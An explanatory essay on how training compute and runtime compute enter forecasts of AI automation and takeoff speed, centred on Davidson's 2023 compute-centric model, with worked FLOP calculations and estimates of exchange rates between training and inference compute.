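# Training compute and runtime compute in models of AI takeoff and automation

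## What are training compute and runtime compute?

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce an AI model. Runtime compute, also called inference compute, is the calculation used to run the finished model. Researchers who forecast how fast AI will automate human jobs usually estimate the two separately, because training compute mostly limits which tasks AI can do, while runtime compute mostly limits how much of that work it can do at once.

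The best-known forecast of this kind is Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which estimates how many years would pass between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built on a 2020 draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) and when somebody could afford it.

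### Counting operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The computer processes text as tokens, word fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. During training, it works through trillions of tokens and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. After training, the parameters stay fixed. To run the model, the computer generates one token, appends it to the text, and repeats.

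Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* calculates training compute by multiplying the speed the chips actually reach, in FLOP/s, by the number of seconds they spend training. A total in FLOP describes a training run well because the run ends, while a rate in FLOP/s is more natural for an AI worker, which has to keep going. The quantities are so large that forecasters think in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, and write 1e11 for a 1 followed by eleven zeros.

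A model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to produce a token, because the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes three times as much compute per token, because after the same forward calculation the computer has to go backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the backward calculation takes twice as many operations as the forward one. At each step, the computer must calculate how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the step's inputs, and each of these calculations takes as many operations as the forward step. The total is about 6N FLOP per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.

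*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out both figures, which remain standard. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token for ordinary training. It uses a longer calculation for reinforcement learning, in which the model also has to generate the answers it learns from. Many recent systems are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters.

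These formulas count physical operations, so they leave out improvements in algorithms, which get more ability from the same arithmetic. Davidson accounts for these improvements with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His unit, the 2020-FLOP, is what one FLOP achieved with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became ten times as efficient as they were in 2020, a training run of 1e25 FLOP would count as 1e26 2020-FLOP. In his model, the same multiplier also increases the number of AIs that a given set of chips can run. This is a simplification. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, noted that savings in training often carry over to running a model, but not always, and that some savings apply only to running.

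### From a training run to a workforce

For example, a developer might train a model with a hundred billion parameters (N = 1e11) on ten trillion tokens of text (D = 1e13). Training takes 1e7 seconds, a little under four months, and the developer then runs the model on the same chips.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 1e11 × 1e13 | 6e24 FLOP |
| Speed the chips must sustain | 6e24 ÷ 1e7 seconds | 6e17 FLOP/s |
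| Cost of running the model | 2 × 1e11 | 2e11 FLOP per token |
| Output if all the chips run it | 6e17 ÷ 2e11 | 3 million tokens per second |
| Copies at 50 tokens per second each | 3 million ÷ 50 | 60,000 |

This is a fairly ordinary training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that an Nvidia H800 chip achieves 15% to 35% of its peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s in the main phase of training. At that rate, between 1,700 and 4,000 chips would be enough for it.

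The chips used to train a model can run many copies of it at once. Training a model with N parameters takes 6N operations per token, and running it takes 2N. Whatever the model's size, chips that processed D tokens in training can therefore process 3D tokens in the same time when they run it. The number of copies depends on how much text the developer trained on, how long the training took and how fast each copy has to run.

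*Counting AGIs* reports that Davidson did the same calculation for GPT-4. He assumed 3e25 FLOP of training compute over 115 days and about 1e12 FLOP per token, which also gives roughly 3 million tokens per second. But he assumed only 10 tokens per second for each copy, which gives 300,000 copies. He then supposed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of GPT-4, and that GPT-6 would increase both tenfold again. Training compute rises a hundredfold at each step and compute per token only tenfold, so the number of copies grows tenfold, to 3 million and then 30 million. But Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, fewer than even the 500 billion or so that Davidson had assumed for GPT-4.

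Models need not keep growing, partly because developers can choose how to divide a training budget between parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many developers now deliberately far exceed that ratio to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run. The example above uses 100 tokens per parameter. With the same 6e24 FLOP, a developer who followed the Chinchilla ratio would train a model of about 220 billion parameters on 4.5 trillion tokens, and the same chips would run about 27,000 copies of it instead of 60,000. So training compute alone does not determine how much compute the model takes to run, even before anyone decides how long the model should think.

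The number of workers a set of chips can run also depends on how much the model reasons before it answers. Many current models write out intermediate steps, try approaches and check them, often at much greater length than the answer itself. Each token of this reasoning takes about 2N FLOP, the same as a token of the answer. If each job takes ten times as many tokens as a direct answer would, the chips that ran 60,000 workers can do the work of only 6,000. The thinking multiplier, ten in this example, is the ratio of the runtime compute a model uses on a task to what it would use by answering directly.

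Headcounts of AI workers are very uncertain, partly because nobody knows quite how many tokens correspond to a day of human work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tried two conversions for GPT-5, which it estimated was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours, a working day is about 240,000 tokens, and GPT-5 is equivalent to 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which makes a working day 800,000 to 8 million tokens and GPT-5 equivalent to 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by a guess at the computing power of the human brain, gives about 100,000.

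### What the simple division leaves out

Chips usually work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train it, but the table uses the same efficiency for both. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed when running models. If the chips in the example ran at half their training efficiency, they could run 30,000 copies.

Operators process many requests together in a batch, mainly because of memory. Before the chips can produce a token, they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored intermediate results for the text so far (the "KV cache"). Fetching the parameters takes the same time for one user as for several hundred. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) looked at Kimi K2.6, a large open model, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips with prompts of 8,000 tokens. It initially calculated that output rises with batch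 size until about 870 people are using the rack at once. Below that number, the chips are idle much of the time while data is fetched. After checking the calculation against real benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that the chips reach 65% of their theoretical speed for arithmetic and 30% for moving data.

The 2N formula becomes less accurate as texts get longer because it omits most of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues could safely omit this work because they mostly used texts of 1,024 tokens. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined when a large model is trained on texts of about 64,000 tokens. AI agents that read whole code repositories can exceed that length. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens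 per second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Some of that forty-fold drop comes from the computation needed to process more input tokens, but the number of tokens alone would predict only about a fourteen-fold drop.

The simple division can still be useful for forecasts that span many orders of magnitude. A threefold or fivefold error in the number of workers matters little if training requirements are uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more, though it matters a lot to a company deciding what it can automate next year.

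### Being able to do a task, and having enough copies to take it over

Davidson distinguishes between tasks that AI can readily *perform* and tasks that it can readily *automate*. AI can readily perform a task if it is good enough at the task that organisations would profit from adapting their work to use it, and could do so within a year if they made this a priority. It can readily automate a task if there is also enough runtime compute to replace everyone who now does the task. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, but his main measure of takeoff speed is based on the tasks AI can readily automate.

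Whether there is enough runtime compute to automate a job depends on the job. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers are about two orders of magnitude fewer than the world's workers, so even if GPT-5 had been able to do everything that people do, OpenAI would not have had enough chips to replace them all. But the leading AI companies had only about 10,000 employees between them, and not all of those were researchers. Seven million digital workers would be far more than enough to automate AI research, and the only obstacle would be whether the AI could do the work.

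A forecast of automation needs two thresholds for each task. The training requirement is the effective compute a training run needs before AI can perform the task, and the runtime requirement is the effective FLOP/s it takes to match one human worker at it. If a forecaster tracked only training, the whole economy would appear to be automated as soon as a capable model finished training. Tracking only the number of copies would also fail, because running more copies of a model that can't do a job doesn't make it able to. The two requirements are harder to separate if extra thinking lets a weaker model do a harder task.

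### Experiments

Experiment compute is the FLOP researchers use to test ideas, excluding the final training run and running AI workers. It can be very large. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running its models. Denain and Wu attribute only 9.6% of the $5 billion to final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. They found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, where final runs made up 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax) of research and development compute spending.

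These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP may be less lopsided, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a big training run. By these estimates, the final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year. This matters for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. A company could use the chips from a finished training run to run thousands of AI researchers, but those researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

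## How does Davidson's 2023 model keep the two apart?

Davidson's forecast comes from the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), a simulation of the world economy in which AI gradually takes over tasks from people. Each task has its own training requirement and runtime requirement. For AI to take over a task, the largest training run has to meet the training requirement, and the compute available for running AIs has to meet the runtime requirement.

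Epoch AI, which programmed the simulation, outlines its mathematics in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. The model has three core formulas, one each for the output of goods and services, hardware research and software research. The inputs to each are capital (machines and equipment), human labour, effective compute, the share of tasks that AI has automated, and a general measure of productivity. The results determine the amount of capital, compute and automation at the next time step. The number of workers and general productivity follow paths fixed in advance.

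### One step of the simulation

Each step starts from the largest training run so far. Its size in 2020-FLOP is the dollars spent on it, multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys and by the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of 2020. In Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, a billion-dollar run in 2030 is about 2e29 2020-FLOP, if prices and algorithms improve as Cotra projected.

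The program then looks up which tasks AI can perform after a training run of that size. Davidson's best guess is that AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks after a run of 1e32 2020-FLOP and 100% after 1e36. He weights each task by the total amount people earned from doing it in 2020.

AI then takes over a task only if there is enough runtime compute to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. If people around the world write a billion emails a day, AIs must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. Whether there is enough compute depends on how many people do the task, how much compute is available for running AIs in that part of the economy, the runtime requirement, and any general advantage AIs have over people, such as not needing sleep. As automation proceeds, people who lose one task to AI move to the remaining tasks, so it takes more AIs to replace them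 there.

Once the program knows which tasks AI has taken over, it calculates output and updates the three numbers that determine the size of the next training run:

- **Software.** Each doubling of all the software research done so far doubles the efficiency of algorithms about 1.25 times.
- **Hardware.** Each doubling of all the hardware research done so far doubles the FLOP per dollar about five times. Davidson fitted this figure to past data, and he has the returns to both kinds of research shrink as technology approaches physical limits.
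- **Spending.** The largest training run takes a growing share of the world's chips until it reaches a cap. After that, spending on it grows with the world's total spending on chips, which doubles about every three years, or faster if AI speeds up economic growth.

Spending and research grow faster after what Davidson calls "wake up", when governments and companies realize how much money AI could make. He places this when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches the cap. Human work on software research grows at 25% a year, and human work on hardware research grows at 17%. The share of the world's compute that runs AI software researchers also rises quickly, to a cap of about 10% in the full report and about 20% in the summary.

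The next step then starts with a larger training run, which may be large enough for new tasks.

### The two sets of thresholds

Davidson based the training requirement of 1e36 on Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI, 1e35 2020-FLOP, which he multiplied by ten because he thought AGI would be harder. He derived the requirement for 20% of tasks from the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective training compute AGI needs than AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess for the gap is 10,000 times, or 4 orders of magnitude.

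The evidence for that number is thin, as Davidson acknowledges. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective training compute as its predecessor, GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size with intelligence, among people and between people and chimpanzees, suggest only about 2. But an AI can be far better at some tasks than at others (a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic), which would widen the gap. He thought anything from 1 to 8 OOMs was plausible.

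Davidson's runtime requirements vary between versions. The summary uses 1e16 FLOP/s for AGI. The full report has central estimates of 1e17 for AGI and 1e15 for AI that performs 20% of tasks, though it also uses 1e16 in a worked example. All of these rates are in 2020-FLOP per second. Part of the difference may come from how he accounts for AGIs' productivity advantage. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson combines 1e17 with a sixfold advantage for AGIs in producing goods and services, from a factor of three for working around the clock and a factor of two for better motivation. Dividing 1e17 by six gives about 1.7e16, which is close to the summary's figure. For research, he adds a factor of ten for faster thinking, which makes the advantage sixtyfold.

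The runtime requirements span 2 orders of magnitude, while the training requirements span 4. This follows from the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model that takes ten times as much compute to run is also trained on ten times as much data, so it takes about a hundred times as much compute to train.

Davidson also points out that some tasks may need more training without needing a bigger model. Cotra's report uses the term "horizon length" for roughly how long a model must work at something before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better. That might be ten seconds for a quick reply or a month for running a project. Training on month-long examples would take about 5 OOMs more compute than training on ten-second ones, but the finished model would take no more FLOP/s to run.

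In Davidson's central figures, however, none of the training gap comes from longer horizons. The Chinchilla rule alone turns a training gap of 4 OOMs into a runtime gap of 2, which is the gap between his runtime requirements of 1e15 and 1e17. If longer horizons accounted for part of the training gap, those requirements would be closer together.

### How the two combine in research

In the full report, Davidson explains the effect of automation on software research with a simple formula:

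I = L^(1−f) × C^f

Here I is the total research input in a year, L is the number of people doing software research, C is the effective compute used to run AIs that do software research, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. The formula leaves out a constant that makes the units match. Research input is proportional to L when f is 0, because people do all the tasks, and to C when f is 1, because AIs do them all.

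The formula comes from Cobb-Douglas, a standard assumption in economics that the inputs to all the tasks multiply together, so neglecting one task hurts the whole project. People do the tasks that AI can't, compute goes to the tasks it can, and the exponents are the shares of tasks in each group.

Training compute affects the share of research tasks that AI can automate, and runtime compute affects how many copies of the AI can run. Extra copies therefore add more to research input when training has automated more of the tasks. Suppose the compute for running AI researchers grows tenfold while the number of human researchers stays the same. Research input grows by a factor of 1.8 if AI has automated a quarter of the tasks, 3.2 if it has automated half, and 10 if it has automated all of them.

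The formula also gives a rough estimate of when AI starts to add more to the growth of research input than hiring does. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds f × 100% to that growth. Davidson expected hiring to add about 25%, so AI overtakes hiring when about a quarter of the tasks are automated.

The FTM itself uses a stricter formula, in which the tasks that AI can't do hold everything back more. Davidson describes what happens when AI automates half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles output as long as AIs keep up. Running far more AIs raises output further, but only by another factor of four, even with unlimited copies. The total gain is therefore at most eightfold, whereas in the simple formula it has no limit. If AI automates 20% of tasks, unlimited copies can only double output. (The FTM also reserves some research tasks for the compute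 used in experiments.)

In Davidson's model, extra chips for running AIs have little value until AI can do nearly everything, when they become very valuable. I think this is the clearest way the model separates training from running.

### Two feedback loops

Better software increases effective compute everywhere, so it helps both with training and with running AIs. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a feedback loop for each:

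- Better software makes the largest training run bigger in 2020-FLOP. AI can then perform more research tasks, which raises f, and the extra research improves software again.
- Better software lets the same chips run more AIs. There are then more AIs working on each automated task, which raises C, and the extra research improves software again.

Better chips have the same two effects, and so does economic growth, because it pays for more chips. Software improvements take effect faster than either, since developers can run a new algorithm on existing chips immediately, while chips with a new design still have to be manufactured.

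The training loop stops contributing once AI can do every research task. The loop from running more copies can continue after that, and Davidson worked out when it would speed up without any new chips. Suppose 1,000 AGIs take a year to double the total amount of software research ever done. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If software efficiency has exactly doubled in the meantime, the same chips can run 2,000 AGIs, and the next doubling also takes a year. If efficiency has more than doubled, the chips can run more than 2,000 AGIs, so the next doubling takes less than a year and the one after that is faster still.

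Davidson estimated that doubling the total research doubles the efficiency of algorithms 1.25 times, slightly more than the one doubling needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Progress in image recognition had suggested about 2.5 doublings, but he halved that figure because researchers get quicker feedback on image recognition than they would on AGI. He put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration at roughly 65%, since returns may have worsened by the time AGI arrives.

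Both loops also rely on the simplification that better algorithms help equally with training and with running. An algorithm that only reduced the compute needed for training would speed up the training loop without increasing the number of copies.

### Why there are usually enough copies

The number of AGIs the training chips can run is the training requirement divided by the length of the training run in seconds, then divided by the runtime requirement. Both requirements are measured in 2020-FLOP, so algorithmic efficiency cancels out and the calculation doesn't require guessing what year it will be.

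In one of Davidson's examples, AGI takes a training run of 1e32 2020-FLOP that lasts four months, or about 1e7 seconds. The chips must therefore deliver 1e25 2020-FLOP/s. After training, the developer uses 10% of this capacity, or 1e24 2020-FLOP/s, to run AGIs that do software research. Each AGI needs 1e16 2020-FLOP/s, so the developer can run 100 million of them.

Davidson guessed that there were about 20,000 good software researchers and that software doubled in efficiency every two years, so a doubling took 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed that a doubling would take a hundred times as much work by the time of AGI, or 4 million researcher-years. A hundred million AGIs working as researchers would finish that in about two weeks by simple division, although Davidson puts it at about a month. Neither figure includes time spent waiting for experiments.

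With his best-guess training requirement of 1e36 2020-FLOP, Davidson estimates that there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time somebody trains the first one. He doesn't show the calculation, but assuming a four-month training run gives the same result. Dividing 1e36 by 1e7 seconds gives 1e29 2020-FLOP/s, which is enough for 1e13 AGIs at 1e16 2020-FLOP/s each. This uses all the training chips, whereas the earlier figure of 100 million AGIs used a tenth of them.

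The table repeats the calculation for different training requirements, with a four-month run and 1e16 FLOP/s per AGI throughout.

| Training requirement (2020-FLOP) | AGIs on all the training chips | AGIs on 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 1e32 | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 1e30 | 10 million | 1 million |
| 1e28 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

This is why Davidson found that runtime compute is "rarely a bottleneck" to automation. By the time anyone can afford a training run of 1e36 FLOP, the world has far more compute than it needs to replace its workers with AI. In most of his scenarios, AI is also improving chips and algorithms very quickly by then, so the number of copies that could be run is growing fast.

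Runtime compute is so abundant in the FTM that large errors in the number of workers don't matter. The model starts with 1.6 million people in AI software research in 2022. Davidson says this is 10 to 100 times too many, but he leaves the number unchanged because training compute nearly always limits automation. His list of the seven most important parameters for takeoff speed starts with the training requirement for AGI, followed by the effective FLOP gap, and doesn't include the runtime requirement.

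The conclusion fails if AGI turns out to be easy to train. Davidson warns that if training takes less than about 1e28, there may not be enough AGIs to speed up research significantly. The bottom row of the table gives ten thousand AGIs, which is about the number of human researchers they would join, though each AGI might get more done. The threshold is higher for other kinds of work. Hardware research employs more people than AI software research, and the full report suggests a threshold of around 1e31 for it, with a note that the number needs confirming. The threshold for replacing the world's several billion workers would be higher still, since at 1e32 the training chips could run a billion AGIs.

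But the table keeps the runtime requirement at 1e16 FLOP/s in every row, which may be too high for the rows with lower training requirements. An AGI that took less compute to train might well be a smaller model that also took less compute to run. The previous section's estimate for GPT-4, 1e12 FLOP per token at ten tokens per second, comes to only 1e13 FLOP/s. If an AGI trained with 1e28 FLOP ran at that rate, the training chips could run 100 million copies instead of 100,000. So runtime compute becomes scarce only if AGI takes little compute to train but a lot to run, for instance because each copy has to generate far more text than a chatbot does.

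### What the model predicted in 2023

Davidson arrived at his main forecast in stages. With a gap of 4 OOMs and growing human investment, but no help from AI, a simple calculation gave a takeoff of about 8 years. The FTM includes delays that the simple calculation leaves out, and it gave about 12 years without AI automation. In the best-guess run, where AI speeds up research and economic growth, takeoff took about 5 years.

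Davidson and Epoch AI then ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing each parameter at random from a range between conservative and aggressive values. They did this with a slightly adjusted version of Cotra's distribution of training requirements, and again with a more aggressive distribution.

| | Median AGI requirement about 1e36 | Median AGI requirement about 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2034 |
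| Median takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |

The headline forecast from June 2023 was a takeoff of about three years, with AGI around 2043. It already includes the option of using extra runtime compute to make up for some missing training. The takeoff figures count only simulation runs that reach full automation before 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years and 2045 instead, evidently from another version of the simulation or its inputs.

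Takeoff is faster when AGI is easier to train, for two reasons. First, a low training requirement for AGI leaves less room for a gap below it. Second, if AI becomes useful early, the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's chips, so developers can expand it quickly by taking a larger share. If the gap is only 2 OOMs, developers could cross most of it this way without new chip factories.

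Davidson adjusted the model's results. He thought delays in gathering data and putting AI to use would generally make takeoff about 30% longer, but he also raised the probability of a takeoff of under a year by about ten percentage points, because AI might improve in a sudden jump. His own median stayed at 3 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 20 years. Later modellers have changed several of the inputs, so 2043 is best read as this model's result under 2023 assumptions.

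### Are the thresholds in the right places?

The FTM needs a training requirement for every level of automation, but Davidson had evidence for only two levels, and that evidence was limited. The program calculates the rest from the effective FLOP gap. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the program sets the distance from about 1% of tasks to 20% at half the distance from 20% to 100%, measured in orders of magnitude. With the best-guess values, AI can perform about 1% of tasks after a training run of 1e30 effective FLOP.

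Oddly, this means that raising the requirement for the hardest tasks can lower it for the easiest. Suppose somebody raises Davidson's requirement for AGI from 1e36 to 1e39 but still believes that 20% of tasks will take 1e32. The gap between those two requirements grows from 4 OOMs to 7, so the distance from 1% to 20% grows from 2 OOMs to 3.5, and the requirement for 1% of tasks falls from 1e30 to about 3e28.

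The dates also move, because the 6% level, which triggers "wake up", falls by roughly a factor of ten. In Cotra's projections, the largest training run initially grows by about 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold increase takes nearly three years. Investors would rush into AI almost three years earlier because of a belief about tasks that AI won't be able to do for decades.

The flaw is easy to repair by setting the lower thresholds relative to the 20% threshold and keeping them there when the AGI requirement changes. This makes no difference with the best-guess values, so the 5-year takeoff doesn't depend on the flaw. It can affect the random runs more, because they vary the AGI requirement and the gap and apply the same spacing rule every time.

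Davidson also doubted the spacing, for a different reason. He guessed that the distance from 1% to 20% is at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. He didn't use this wider spacing because it conflicts with experience when AGI is easy to train. If AGI takes 1e30 FLOP and the gap from 20% to 100% is 4 OOMs, AI should have been able to perform 1% of tasks after a training run of only 1e22. Developers had already done runs of 3e24, and AI was nowhere near adding the $500 billion a year that he thought 1% of the world's cognitive work was worth. The narrower spacing puts the 1% threshold at 1e24, which conflicts much less with experience.

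That choice probably lengthened the median takeoff, which was 2.9 years. Davidson and Epoch AI redrew the other parameters whenever a random draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, and this alone reduced the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. With the wider spacing that Davidson believed in, more of the large gaps would have been rejected.

The wider spacing still wouldn't make runtime compute scarce. With the best-guess values, it puts the training threshold for 1% of tasks at 1e28 FLOP, 4 OOMs below the threshold for 20%. By the rule that a hundredfold drop in training compute goes with a tenfold drop in runtime compute, those tasks would need about 1e13 FLOP/s per worker instead of 1e15. The chips used for a four-month training run of 1e28 FLOP could then run about 100 million AIs, while 1% of the world's work takes the equivalent of a few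 tens of millions of people.

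## How much training can longer thinking at runtime replace?

A model with less training compute than a task requires can sometimes still do the task by using more compute while it runs. Davidson's simulation allows for this, so its forecasts depend partly on the exchange rate, which is how many OOMs of extra runtime compute per task make up for one OOM less training compute. Measurements so far imply rates between roughly 0.5 and 2.5. Extra runtime compute can usually replace only one or two OOMs of training compute, and it replaces the most on tasks where answers are easy to check.

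### Ways to move compute between training and running

The simplest technique is to have the model answer the same question many times and pick one of the answers. This moves compute from training to runtime by giving a weaker model more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, but a model that solves it one time in a thousand has less than a 10% chance. Somebody or something also has to recognise the right answer, which may only require running some tests if the answer is a computer program, but may require a doctor if it is medical advice.

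Search also moves compute to runtime. The computer explores possible next steps, estimates how promising each is, and looks further ahead from the best ones. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and replies. A larger tree takes more compute per move, but it lets a weaker neural network play as well as a stronger one.

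Step-by-step reasoning before the answer, also called chain of thought, is a third way to use runtime compute in place of training.

Training a small model for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends makes the opposite trade, using more training compute to reach a given quality but less compute to run the model. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models' size relative to the Chinchilla optimum has roughly halved every 15 months.

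Distillation also uses extra training compute to save runtime compute. The developer trains a smaller model on answers from a larger, more capable one. If the larger model thought for a long time about each answer, the smaller one may learn to give similar answers with less thinking.

Developers can combine training a small model on extra text, which reduces runtime compute, with drawing many samples from it, which increases runtime compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculated which model to train if users will draw many samples. With the same runtime compute, a model half the size can produce twice as many samples. They fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that the best model is much smaller than the Chinchilla rule suggests and trained on far more text. When they trained models like this, the results matched the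 prediction. But all of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any sample was right, which assumes a checker that can always identify a correct answer.

### Early measurements

The first direct measurement of this tradeoff came from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games to measure their relative strength. Jones then varied the size of the search tree from 1 to 512 positions on the 9×9 board. At the same playing strength, ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much runtime compute, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude of runtime compute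 for each order of magnitude of training compute. Training can't replace any more runtime compute in this way once the tree is down to a single position, because there is no search left to remove.

Jones had thought of runtime compute as much cheaper than training compute and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation was that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might face.

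In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI measured the effect of choosing among many answers. They collected 8,500 school maths problems and trained versions of GPT-3 to write out solutions. They also trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. This way, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain about equal to that from making the model 30 times larger.

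With one attempt per problem, the small model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to answer without writing out its working. Sampling more solutions improved performance up to about 400 per problem. Performance then declined, probably because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

The 30-fold figure leaves out the compute needed for the extra answers, so it is not an exchange rate. Writing 100 solutions with the small model and checking them with a verifier of the same size takes about as much compute as writing seven solutions with the large one. If both models were originally trained on the same amount of text, the small one uses a thirtieth of the training compute and about seven times the runtime compute, which is an exchange rate of about 0.6.

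Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed such results in 2023 and estimated the largest tradeoff each technique allows between training and runtime compute. The table gives their estimates as reproduced in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The last column divides the runtime figure by the training figure.

| Technique | Moves compute to | Training span (OOMs) | Runtime span (OOMs) | Exchange rate |
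|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model for longer | Training | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pruning (removing parameters that matter little) | Training | About 1 | About 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Runtime | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Many samples, cheap checking | Runtime | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Many samples, expensive checking | Runtime | 1 | 1.45 | 1.5 |

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that each technique can cut either training or runtime compute by a factor of about 10 if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of 10. Repeated sampling is an exception when checking answers takes little compute. It can then replace a thousandfold increase in training compute, but only with a million times as much runtime compute. They had no figures for chain of thought, which has since become the main way to use extra runtime compute.

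### What reasoning models get from longer thinking

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning models", which developers train to produce long chains of thought. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model, using a curve that relates training compute to benchmark scores for a family of models. On maths and science questions, it estimates that an ordinary model would need about ten times as much training compute to match the early reasoning models, with estimates for individual cases ranging from 1 to 100 times.

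Longer thinking accounts for only part of that gain, because the models also had additional training. Epoch AI could separate the two effects because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, so each was equivalent to roughly tripling training compute. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. By token count, 1 to 1.3 OOMs of thinking therefore replaced about half an OOM of training, or 2 to 2.6 OOMs of thinking per OOM of training.

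The philosopher Toby Ord plotted the same model's scores on competition maths problems against the number of tokens it used. The plot is close to a straight line on a logarithmic token scale, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount to the score.

A larger comparison from August 2026 gives a lower exchange rate. Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best models at each level of training compute and thinking length. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of models used 111,000 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute used 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 OOMs, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,000, which is 1.2 OOMs. The models with more training compute are probably newer on average, so better algorithms may explain some of their advantage.

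Counting tokens also overstates the extra compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller, so it uses fewer FLOP per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would have about a third of the parameters, so fourteen times as many tokens would take only 4.6 times as much compute. The exchange rate would be about 0.7 instead of 1.2. The same correction lowers the Claude estimate to between 1.5 and 2.

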